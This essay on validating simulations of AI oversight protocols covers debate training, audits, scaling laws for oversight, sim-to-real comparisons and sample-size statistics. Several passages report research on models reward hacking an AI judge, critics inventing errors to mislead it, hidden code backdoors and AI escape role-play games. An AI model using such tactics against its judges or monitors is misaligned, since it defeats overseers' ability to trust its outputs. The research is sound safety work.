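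The measured effect of audits depends on how often the simulated agents report before audits begin, whether they learn from the audits, and for how long. On one subset of the witness patterns, training for four times as long lowered the share of unsafe tasks completed from 42% to 27%, so a study that stopped at the usual point would have understated the audits' eventual effect. If the deployed model does not learn from audits, neither figure applies to it.

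## Testing with agents that learn, grow stronger or become more numerous

The networks in Casheekar and Tangirala's audit game changed their behaviour because training rewarded them for it. A scripted agent's rules and abilities stay the same however long the protocol runs, and a result for ten copies of it may not hold for a thousand. Real systems learn, improve and multiply, and a conclusion that was correct at the time of testing can become wrong after any of these changes.

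### Behaviour measured under one rule

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the common practice of predicting the effects of a new economic policy from estimates of how people had spent, invested or set wages in the past. He objected that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy can change the behaviour that the prediction takes as given.

The best-known example is the link between inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment was often lower when inflation was higher. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and then the jobs don't appear.

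The Lucas critique applies to any simulation whose behavioural rules come from measurements. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of ordinary wrong answers but 90% of wrong answers written in a certain style. If 1% of the model's wrong answers have that style, the judge accepts 20.7% of wrong answers overall, and a researcher might write that figure into the simulation. Then a company starts using the judge's verdicts to train the model. Training rewards accepted answers, so the style spreads. Once half of the wrong answers have it, the judge accepts 55% of all wrong answers, although the judge hasn't changed.

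Economists responded to Lucas by modelling people's goals and constraints, which they hoped would stay the same under a new policy. Debate theory similarly assumes that training has continued until neither debater can do better by changing its strategy, without assuming any particular way of arguing. Most debate experiments have only prompted their debaters rather than training them, so they don't test what happens when training reaches that point.

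Training may not lead agents to the behaviour that theory predicts. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a claim too hard to check. One agent, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is easy to check. In theory, this favours honest play, provided that the estimator responds as well as possible to the prover.

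In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play both roles on questions about long stories. The agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find the best available strategy, which is also why the teams in the audit game stayed silent.

Their evidence about larger models is weak. They started with a model of only one billion parameters and trained for at most 100 iterations, updating the prover in every fifth one, so it had at most 20 updates. They argue that small scale isn't the whole explanation, but showing that would require training larger models for longer.

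### Debaters trained to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided early evidence that training could help. Copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debated each other about stories that the judge couldn't read, and earned rewards for speeches that made the judge more confident in their side. Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%. It also made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although the reward didn't depend on the correct answer.

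Consultants trained in the same way became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants seemed to quote fewer and mostly repeated themselves.

Most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge arguments for both answers, rather than from rebuttals. Averaged over the course of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% with a debate. When it read side-by-side arguments for opposite answers from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time.

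The debaters in that experiment were small, and each had to defend an assigned answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reported a larger test in which the model had to solve the problem itself. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts as the reward. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting errors in those verdicts instead of doing the task well.

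Researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and was not trained. In the baseline, the judge read each solution alone. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which saw the solution and argued against it. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

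In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver had learned tactics aimed at the judge instead of at solving the problem. One of these tactics appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

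With a critic, the judge's performance stayed fairly stable. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is less certain than the baseline's decline because it comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the statistical analysis treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

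Some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline trained equally slowly would help separate this effect from that of debate. Slower learning does not obviously explain the higher peak.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Adding an opponent doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge, because the opponent has it too. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

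Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and co-authors, who also trained debaters on maths problems in 2026. The solver in that experiment became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton's team suspects that the problems were too easy, since the model could already solve most of them and the judge could already assess the solutions. The experiments also differed in their models and training methods, so this explanation is only a guess. Together, the two experiments show that accuracy can rise whether or not the judge's verdicts remain trustworthy. A company might accept untrustworthy verdicts if it wants only better solutions, but not if it also relies on them.

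Training can also reverse a conclusion about the number of rounds. Extra rounds had made little difference with prompted models, and Kenton and colleagues likewise found no benefit from letting the solver answer the critic when the judge was at full strength. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the version with a reply kept the judge most reliable, followed by the version with only a critic and then the baseline. Dropping the reply after testing it with a strong judge would therefore have removed something that a weaker judge needed.

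Prompted behaviour didn't always last under training either. Solvers told to give wrong answers ended up about as accurate as the others, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them. But when the judge was weak, critics told to mislead it kept inventing errors throughout training. An experiment that prompts a model to play a deceptive or honest role is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave after many rounds of reward.

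Instead of training a model, researchers can have it write several arguments and keep the one that the judge rates highest, which takes less compute. Kenton and colleagues report that Gould and colleagues (2026) used this method and found little benefit from optimising the critic as well as the solver. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, however, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic had to learn too.

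The substitute also misses rare tactics. If a model uses a tactic in one argument out of 1,000, a set of 16 arguments has a 1.6% chance of containing it, whereas training can lead the model to use that tactic regularly.

### Average errors and reachable errors

A scripted judge usually makes random mistakes, which a debater can't predict and exploit. According to Carro and colleagues, a theoretical paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The relevant measure is then the judge's accuracy on the worst claim a debater can steer it to, not its average accuracy across claims.

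Suppose a judge scores 98% on an ordinary test, and a dishonest debater can choose which of 50 claims will decide the debate. If the judge's mistakes are random, the choice doesn't help, and the debater has a 2% chance of fooling the judge. If the judge always gets the same claims wrong, and those claims are scattered at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 is among them, and a debater that has learned where the judge goes wrong can choose it.

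Voudouris and co-authors suggest juries of different judges as a possible defence, since a claim that fools one judge may not fool the others. Carro and colleagues tested juries and found that human juries did best when each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But their debaters argued fixed positions and didn't search for the judges' weak points, so the experiment measures only average errors.

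The problem remains when the model acts as its own judge. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that when a model learns from its own verdicts without a reference answer, those verdicts stop tracking correctness.

### Signs that learning has left the conclusion intact

The most useful check is to measure the judge's accuracy throughout training, using tasks with known answers that the model is never trained on. If accuracy holds steady as the reward rises, that is a good sign, but if it falls, the model is exploiting the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, they found that the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A weakness that shows up on a few tasks may therefore affect many others.

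A steady win rate doesn't show that learning has finished, because both players may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. If later solvers beat the same critic more often than earlier ones, the solver is still learning. Solvers stopped making clear progress after about 40% of training and critics after about 25%, so earlier results describe players that were still learning. There was no sign that the players were cycling through strategies.

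Showing the arguments to a second judge that played no part in training also helps. Arnesen and colleagues measured how often different versions of each model won with the original judge and with another judge. The correlation between the two sets of win rates was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned what convinced one particular judge. However, this test won't reveal a weakness that both judges share.

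These checks need repeating whenever the debaters receive more training against the judge, or someone changes the judge, the reward or the limits on what debaters may write. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* does not cover training, so its test of whether a critic is better than the judge should also be rerun on the trained critic.

### Stronger agents

Even if nobody trains a model against the overseer, the next model may be more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how oversight will change as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and rate both players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the opponent's rating is higher by *d* points, the overseer wins with probability

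1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

An equal opponent gives the overseer a 50% chance, and an opponent 400 points stronger gives it 9%.

Each model has a rating for each role in each game and a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Engels and colleagues propose that skill in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again once the model has mastered the game.

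The test of this used a toy game called Counting-to-21, in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who can always leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 is certain to win. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the predicted shape. Once a model had found the winning strategy, being more capable gave it no further advantage.

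Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games closer to real oversight, including debate. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

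| Game | Overseer's skill as models improve | Opponent's skill as models improve | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The percentages don't rank the four protocols, because random play would succeed at different rates in each. A debate judge who tossed a coin would be right half of the time, so debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, even though it looks much safer than the others. A random player would almost never win the other games as the overseer.

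Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates from fitted lines and did not observe them directly. The rates are for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose that an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and that game skill rises one point for every point of general ability. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then works half of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each works 76% of the time and both work 58% of the time. With four steps, the figure falls to 52%, because there are more chances to fail.

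Nobody ran these chains. The calculation assumes that the lines continue without flattening, that one step's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that a model which passes oversight becomes a trustworthy overseer. A small error in a slope can also change the result substantially. If the opponent's skill in the example rises by 1.5 points per general point instead of one, the chance of success in a single step drops from 50% to 24%.

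In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often as the opponent, mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. Among the flaws that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape detection. Once nearly every model can write a working flaw, this source of improvement runs out. A straight line fitted to the earlier models' results would then overestimate how often stronger models win, unless they also become better at hiding flaws.

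The opponents were also only prompted to deceive, and the strongest date from early 2025. Skill in Debate and Wargames might not stay flat in models trained to win.

A researcher can test such a trend by fitting it to the weaker models and predicting the strongest model's results before running that model. The trend is more trustworthy if it predicts the overseer's and the opponent's results separately, because errors in the two can cancel out in a combined score. Even then, it supports predictions only for gaps about as large as those tested.

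Researchers need to retest when a new model is more capable than any they have tested, or when the old model was harmless only because it couldn't do the task. If an overseer caught every working flaw but the old model produced just three, that result is almost no evidence of how the overseer would do against a model that can produce 300. Replacing the overseer with a better model can also be a reason to retest, since debate helps less when the judge is already as good as the critic.

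### More agents

Researchers often study a small group and use a simulation to extend the result to a large one, as psychologists have done with memory. People who recall a list of words together produce fewer distinct words in total than the same number of people working alone. The usual explanation is that hearing other people's words disrupts each person's own way of remembering.

In 2015, Christian Luhmann and Suparna Rajaram built this explanation into simulated agents. Each agent had a probability of recalling each of 40 words. Hearing a word made an agent more likely to recall it and less likely to recall some others. They simulated groups of up to about a hundred agents. The model predicted that the loss from working together would grow until groups had about eight members and then shrink, because eight people working alone would already recall nearly all the words between them.

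In *Empirical tests of large-scale collaborative recall*, Gates, Suchow and Griffiths (2017) tested the prediction online with groups of 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16. They found a loss in groups of 3 and 16 but none in groups of 2, 4 or 8, so there was no loss where the model had predicted the largest one.

This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. Each condition had only 12 groups of eight, and the standardised difference was 0.11, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to 0.9, which includes the 0.60 found in groups of three. The experiment also found no significant change in the loss with group size (*p* = 0.33). An experiment needs about 45 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.60, however many people are in each group.

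The second experiment placed people in networks where each could send words only to their neighbours. The model had predicted that people who shared a neighbour would remember similar words even if they never communicated. In the experiment, only direct neighbours did. But the experiment differed from the simulation in the rule most likely to matter. Simulated agents could repeat a word they had heard, while the software stopped people from doing so. Gates and colleagues acknowledge that allowing repetition would probably have produced more spread.

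People in large groups also behaved in a way that the model didn't include. Some participants said they felt they were competing, because everyone was racing to submit words first. The model's rule was measured in groups of three, so it couldn't include a reaction that begins only in larger groups.

### What code can predict about population size

In August 2026, Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, offered a way to divide this problem. They write the effect of a mechanism in a population of *N* agents as

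*E*(*N*) = Σ *q*ⱼ(*N*) Δⱼ(*N*) + interactions.

Each *j* is a route by which information can affect a decision. The exposure *q* is the share of decisions that the information reaches, and the response Δ is how much a decision changes when the information reaches it. Researchers can often calculate *q* from the program, but for language models they have to measure Δ.

Suppose an agent that sees misconduct warns four others chosen at random, and a warning makes an agent 60 percentage points more likely to refuse to work with the offender. In a population of 41, the warning reaches 10% of the other agents and raises refusals by 6 points on average. In a population of 401, it reaches 1% and raises them by 0.6 points. The average effect shrinks because the warning reaches a smaller share of the agents, even though each agent that hears it responds just as strongly.

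In one of Wu and Xiao's scripted simulations, the share of decisions for which relevant gossip was available fell from 75% to 1.3% as the population grew a hundredfold. With a public record, the share stayed near 93%. They found that the population at which gossip stops working is proportional to the number of agents each message reaches multiplied by how long the message lasts.

This rule did not hold in their first version, where agents could remember only 20 reports. They suggest that new reports pushed out old ones before the old ones expired. A team of language models that can keep only part of its message history might have the same problem.

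Wu and Xiao then tested language models in a game where each agent decides whether to give something to a partner. A small society included one scripted agent that refused to give. With eight agents, gossip led agents to refuse ten times to give to a partner with a bad reputation. With 64 agents, gossip reached none of the 945 decisions.

The stated population size had no detectable effect on responses when the prompt gave only the number of agents that had reported a partner, but the responses of both model families tested varied with population size when the prompt also gave the percentage. An overseer who adds percentages to a list of complaints could therefore make a protocol sensitive to population size.

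The method is better at predicting whether an effect will fade than the exact population size at which it will. In one outside model with limited memory, it predicted the transition at a population two to two and a half times too small. It also wrongly predicted that population size would not affect one language model's behavior, which in fact changed sharply with the percentage. All the language-model tests used one kind of game.

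To show that a conclusion still holds as the population grows, researchers can calculate the agents' exposure to messages at the planned size, measure responses to prompts that describe a group of that size, and then run the real agents at two or more sizes. If exposure and response together don't explain the results, the agents are interacting in a way the calculation leaves out, and a forecast for a larger population isn't justified. Researchers need a new calculation whenever they add agents or change who receives messages, how long the messages last or how the prompt presents them.

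### When the model changes but its name does not

Separating calculated exposure from measured responses also helps after a model update. The update can change how agents respond to a message, but it doesn't change how many agents the message reaches if the program still sends it to the same number. In that case, the researcher can keep the calculated exposure and repeat only the measurements.

Wu and Xiao found that model updates usually changed the size of a response more than its direction. After an update, a bad report about a partner still reduced giving, and a report about someone else still had no detectable effect. But the rate of giving without any report rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, under the same model name. An overseer therefore needs to record the date as well as the model, and to repeat a few measurements regularly even when the developer announces no update.

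Two checks of 24 decisions each would detect a change from 60% to 93% about four times in five. Detecting a change from 60% to 65% as reliably would take about 1,500 decisions per check, so the overseer has to decide in advance how large a change would matter.

Small changes matter most when the direction of an effect depends on the level of some quantity. In the scripted debate, an update that lowered the judge's accuracy in each round from 55% to 45% would turn the gain from extra rounds into a loss. In the audit example with four witnesses, an update that raised the starting rate of silence from 60% to 93% would push the team past the threshold and reverse the result of training, even if every agent still responded to audits in the same direction.

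## Designing the experiment that links simulation to real models

A simulation can pass every check on its code, its behavioural rules and its agents' errors and still lead to a false conclusion. A linking experiment tests the conclusion directly by running matched conditions in the simulation and with real models, then comparing the results.

### A precedent from robotics

Robotics researchers often test navigation programs in simulation, and they can check the results by running the programs on a real robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a lab with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into a simulator called Habitat. Nine navigation programs then attempted the same trips in the lab and in the simulator, for a total of 405 in each. The real trips took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

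The measure of agreement was the correlation between the programs' performance in simulation and on real robots. With settings close to those of a 2019 competition, the correlation for success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every program did very well in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The programs had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulated physics that let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, whereas a real robot stopped. With sliding turned off, the correlation rose to 0.84.

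The second figure is probably too optimistic. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, kept the one that agreed best with the real results, and reported its correlation for the same nine programs. Even without that search, nine programs are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.97 for the higher correlation and from −0.55 to 0.75 for the lower one. The sliding itself, which no real robot could do, is better evidence.

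A poor correlation can also be good enough for some decisions. On a score that combines success with the length of the route, the original settings put 9 of the 36 pairs of programs in the wrong order, but they still ranked first the program that performed best in reality.

### Predictions before results

The first step is to write down what the simulation predicts in each condition and which results would count against it. In the scripted debate, three rounds are better than one if the judge is right more often than not. A pilot study might find three sets of tasks on which real judges are right 70%, 50% and 40% of the time after one round.

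| Tasks | One round | Simulation's prediction for three rounds | Baseline's prediction for three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges are usually right | 70% | 78.4% | 70% |
| Judges are at chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Judges are usually misled | 40% | 35.2% | 40% |

The baseline assumes that judges decide after the first round and ignore the rest.

If researchers test only the first set, perhaps because they hope longer debates work, a gain could also mean that longer debates help on any task, for a reason the simulation leaves out. The second set tests for this, because the simulation predicts no gain on it. The third set is the most demanding test, because the simulation predicts that extra rounds will make judges worse, which few people would expect.

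Conditions with no expected effect are especially important when language models simulate people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison covering 156 published studies. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A test that included only human experiments with significant effects would have missed the second result.

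*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adopts a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them is noise. The method it builds on also used positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect. In the debate experiment, the researcher could run the one-round condition twice to measure the noise, and give some judges a decisive hint to check that the experiment can detect an improvement.

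The one-round figures from the pilot can't also be used as results. Judges did badly on some tasks in the third set only by bad luck, so accuracy on that set will probably rise when new judges try it, however long the debate is. The main experiment therefore needs new one-round judgements alongside the three-round ones.

Writing down the prompts in advance matters too. Trying another wording on a language model takes almost no effort, and if a researcher tries 20 wordings that make no difference, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends disclosing every prompt tried, including the abandoned ones.

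### What to match, what to vary and what to hold back

The real and simulated conditions should use the same tasks wherever possible. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared real robots' performance with two sets of simulated results. The correlation was −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for simulations built to mirror the real tasks.

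How closely the simulation must match reality depends on the claim. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), researchers tested simulated robots on picking up a banana, then replaced it with a carrot, a hot dog and other objects. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the robots' control models did not.

A simulated debate matches one with real models when both give the judge the same information and use the same speaking order and stopping rule. Incentives are harder to match, because a model told to lie may do it badly. If simulated agents learn from fines, the real models need training under those fines too.

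The researcher should then vary the conditions under which the conclusion is supposed to hold, mainly the model family and the prompt wording. The perturbation tests used to compare models with scripts also work here. Each family should be tested with each wording, since otherwise a difference between families could be caused by the prompts. Four families, three wordings and the three sets of tasks make 36 combinations, each with a one-round and a three-round version.

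The researcher should hold back some conditions until the simulation and the analysis are fixed. Kadian and colleagues' tuned correlation lacked this check. Testing three more programs after they had chosen the settings would have given a fairer estimate. The held-back conditions should resemble the intended use. If the company wants to oversee next year's model, it is better to hold back the newest model available than one picked at random. A researcher who adjusts the simulation after seeing the results on these conditions needs new conditions for the test.

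### Comparing the simulation with something simpler

A simulation can predict real results fairly well and still do no better than a much simpler method. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were only 7% larger than those of simple regressions fitted to human data. But their errors in predicting the messages' average effects were about nine percentage points, 2.1 times as large as the regressions' errors.

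Li and Ji also chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message. Using that prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. The comparison with a baseline should therefore use the quantity that the conclusion is about. For an oversight protocol, this is usually the difference the protocol makes.

A small amount of real data is sometimes the best baseline. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated experiments on foreign-policy decisions and combined the results with part of the human data. When they used a quarter of the human data, the average error was 0.085 with the simulation and 0.086 without it.

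Experiments on oversight need separate baselines for the protocol and the simulation. Consultancy can be a weak baseline for the protocol. In a small experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, it gave the AI less incentive to argue for the truth than leaving the judge to decide alone.

Debate also uses more computing than consultancy, which might explain its advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this by adding a second consultant instead of a critic. On one pairing where debate had gained 14 points, the second consultant gained only 2.1, which could easily be chance.

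### Measures of agreement

**Agreement in direction** is enough for deciding only whether to adopt a protocol, provided the protocol adds little burden. It is also the easiest measure to pass by luck. Zhu and colleagues' simulated groups matched the direction of the human effect in five of six comparisons, but coin tosses would do at least as well 11% of the time.

Counting "no significant effect" as a match can make agreement look much better than it is. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the effects depended on people's characteristics, such as age or ideology. The simulation and the human data agreed in 91 of 108 comparisons (84%), but in all 91, neither showed a significant effect. In the other 17, either the simulation or the human data did, but not both. Researchers should report agreement separately for conditions with a real effect and conditions without one.

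**Rank correlation** compares the order of several protocols or conditions, and is useful for choosing the best few for further testing. It needs more than a handful of items. *A Practical Recipe* compared five robot-control models in three simulators, and a random order of five items has a 4% chance of a correlation of 0.9 or higher. In the same study, one simulator's ranking matched the real one exactly when the researchers varied the wording of instructions, but had zero correlation with it when they varied lighting and image quality.

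Rank correlation treats a swap between two nearly equal protocols the same as a swap between a good one and a bad one. *A Practical Recipe* therefore also measured the real difference between items that the simulator ranked in the wrong order.

An **equivalence test**, like those Bin Tareaf used, is the right tool for showing that a protocol makes no difference or that a simulated figure is close enough to use. The margin should be smaller than any difference that would change the decision. These tests need a lot of data. To show that one and three rounds are within five points of each other on the second set of tasks, the researcher needs about 1,700 judgements of each kind, even if the true difference is zero.

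**Error in predicted effect size** matters when someone has to weigh a benefit against a drawback, and correlation doesn't measure it. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), the effects in five simulated experiments had a correlation of 0.92 with the human effects but were typically about five times too large.

A simple measure is the average gap between predicted and real effects, compared with the baseline's average gap. Liu and colleagues use a concordance coefficient, which works like a correlation but also falls when the predictions are too high, too low or too spread out. Suppose the real gains in three conditions are 2, 4 and 6 points and the simulation predicts 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is 1, but the concordance is 0.08. Liu and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model and agent design, and none scored above 0.3.

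### Adjusting for a different mix of cases

Even a well-matched experiment may contain a different mix of tasks from the work a company needs to oversee. Transportability is the study of when, and how, an effect measured in one population can be applied to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of the same age in the same way in both cities, then

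effect in the target = Σ_z (effect within *z*) × (share of the target in *z*).

Here *z* is the age group and New York is the target. For debate, *z* could be whether the critic is better than the unaided judge at checking a given kind of task. Suppose debate adds 14 points to accuracy where the critic is better and nothing elsewhere. If 30% of the company's tasks are of the first kind, the expected gain is

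0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 0 = 4.2 points.

If 60% of the tasks in the experiment were of that kind, its average gain was 8.4 points, twice what the company should expect. (This works for accuracy because overall accuracy is an average over tasks. Macro-F1, the score behind the 14-point gains reported earlier, can't be averaged in this way.)

The calculation is correct only if *z* captures every difference that matters. If the company's judges are also more hurried than those in the experiment, the gain may be less than 14 points even where the critic is better.

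The choice of *z* matters because a variable that is only correlated with the real cause can give the wrong answer. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. If New Yorkers' skills differ only because they learn earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and re-weighting by skill would introduce an error. If the skills differ because the ages do, re-weighting is necessary. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the researcher needs some knowledge of the causes. In debate, general ability can be a misleading substitute for skill at checking. The debater was the stronger problem-solver in all five debate pairings, but two of the pairings gained nothing.

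The simple formula also fails if the protocol changes *z*. Suppose debate helps only when the judge checks the critic's objection. With one pair of models, judges did their own checking in 82% of the consultancies they got right but in only 31% of the debates they got right. A researcher who used the rate from before the company introduced debate would overestimate the gain, so the weights should be the rates under debate.

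Pearl and Bareinboim recommend drawing a diagram of the causes and marking each one that might work differently in the target setting. The diagram then shows which causes are assumed to work the same way in both settings, so others can challenge those assumptions.

No formula can give the effect of debate on kinds of tasks that nobody tested. If a tenth of the company's tasks are of a new kind, where debate might have any effect from a 20-point loss to a 14-point gain, the expected gain across all tasks is between 2.2 and 5.6 points.

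### How many cases are enough

Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time under the old protocol and 80% under the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

7.85 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20)/0.05² ≈ 1,090 judgements.

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the sample. Detecting the 4.2-point gain above, from 75% to 79.2%, would take about 1,570 judgements in each group.

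Using the same tasks for both protocols can reduce the number of tasks needed. If the new protocol alone gets the right verdict on 10% of tasks and the old one alone does on 5%, about 470 tasks are enough. Human judges would remember a task they had already seen, so different people should judge it under each protocol.

Showing that a gain depends on a condition takes more data than showing that the gain exists. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 84% where the critic is better takes about 140 judgements in each of two groups. Showing that this gain is larger than the gain where the critic is not better takes about 310 judgements in each of four groups, if accuracy there stays at 70%.

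The second example concerns rare failures. As with the 300 random settings earlier, 300 independent runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰ for a failure rate of *f*, drops to 5%. A single failure raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the 300 runs were 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and each task always had the same outcome, the limit with no failures would be 9.5%.

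For the third example, suppose a researcher has five pairs of models, and debate helps three of them. Some measurement, such as how much better the critic is than the judge, is higher for all three successes than for both failures. There are ten ways to choose which three of the five rank highest, so a measurement unrelated to whether debate helps would separate the successes from the failures this way one time in ten. If the researcher tried three such measurements, also unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one would do so is 27%. With four successes and four failures, one measurement chosen in advance would separate them by luck only one time in 70.

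### Why a thousand runs can be one observation

All runs of a model share the same training, so any quirk of the model can affect all of them. More runs give a more precise picture of that model with the prompts used, but almost no information about how much models differ from one another. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating a model's outputs as independent participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

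In the five debate pairings, each gain was measured on up to 976 tasks, and the three large gains were clearly different from zero. But if the pairings were a random sample of possible pairings, the average gain could be anywhere from −0.6 to 18.5 points, and the 95% range for the next pairing's gain would run from about −14 to 32. More pairings would narrow these ranges, but another thousand tasks per pairing would barely do so.

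Testing more models on the same tasks does not enlarge the sample proportionally. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three language models reviewed the same 465 code changes. Pooling the reviews would have tripled the apparent sample size but added far less information, because some changes are hard for any model to review. The researchers instead decided in advance to look for an effect in the same direction in all three models.

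Rewordings of one question are not independent either. If the results for ten rewordings have a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as 1.8 separate questions, so 100 questions with ten wordings each are equivalent to about 180 questions, not 1,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that allow for such clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument* instead estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole questions along with all their rewordings.

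The right calculation also depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The confidence interval is wider for the population, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. An overseer who will face new tasks needs the population accuracy, and one who will also face new models has to treat the models as a sample too.

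## Deciding how much evidence a use requires

A linking experiment can take thousands of judgements. A simulation that only suggests an idea does not need that much evidence, but one that helps decide whether to release a dangerous system may need more. Engineers and medical regulators match the evidence they require to the decision it supports.

### Influence and consequence

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40 (short for "verification and validation"), a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works.

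The user first states a **question of interest**, the question about the world that someone has to answer. Pathmanathan (2024), a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. Asking whether the implant is safe would be too broad.

The **context of use** is a description of what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. For the implant, engineers might combine simulated stresses with fatigue tests on real samples.

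The user then assesses the model's risk, which has two parts. **Model influence** is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. **Decision consequence** is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

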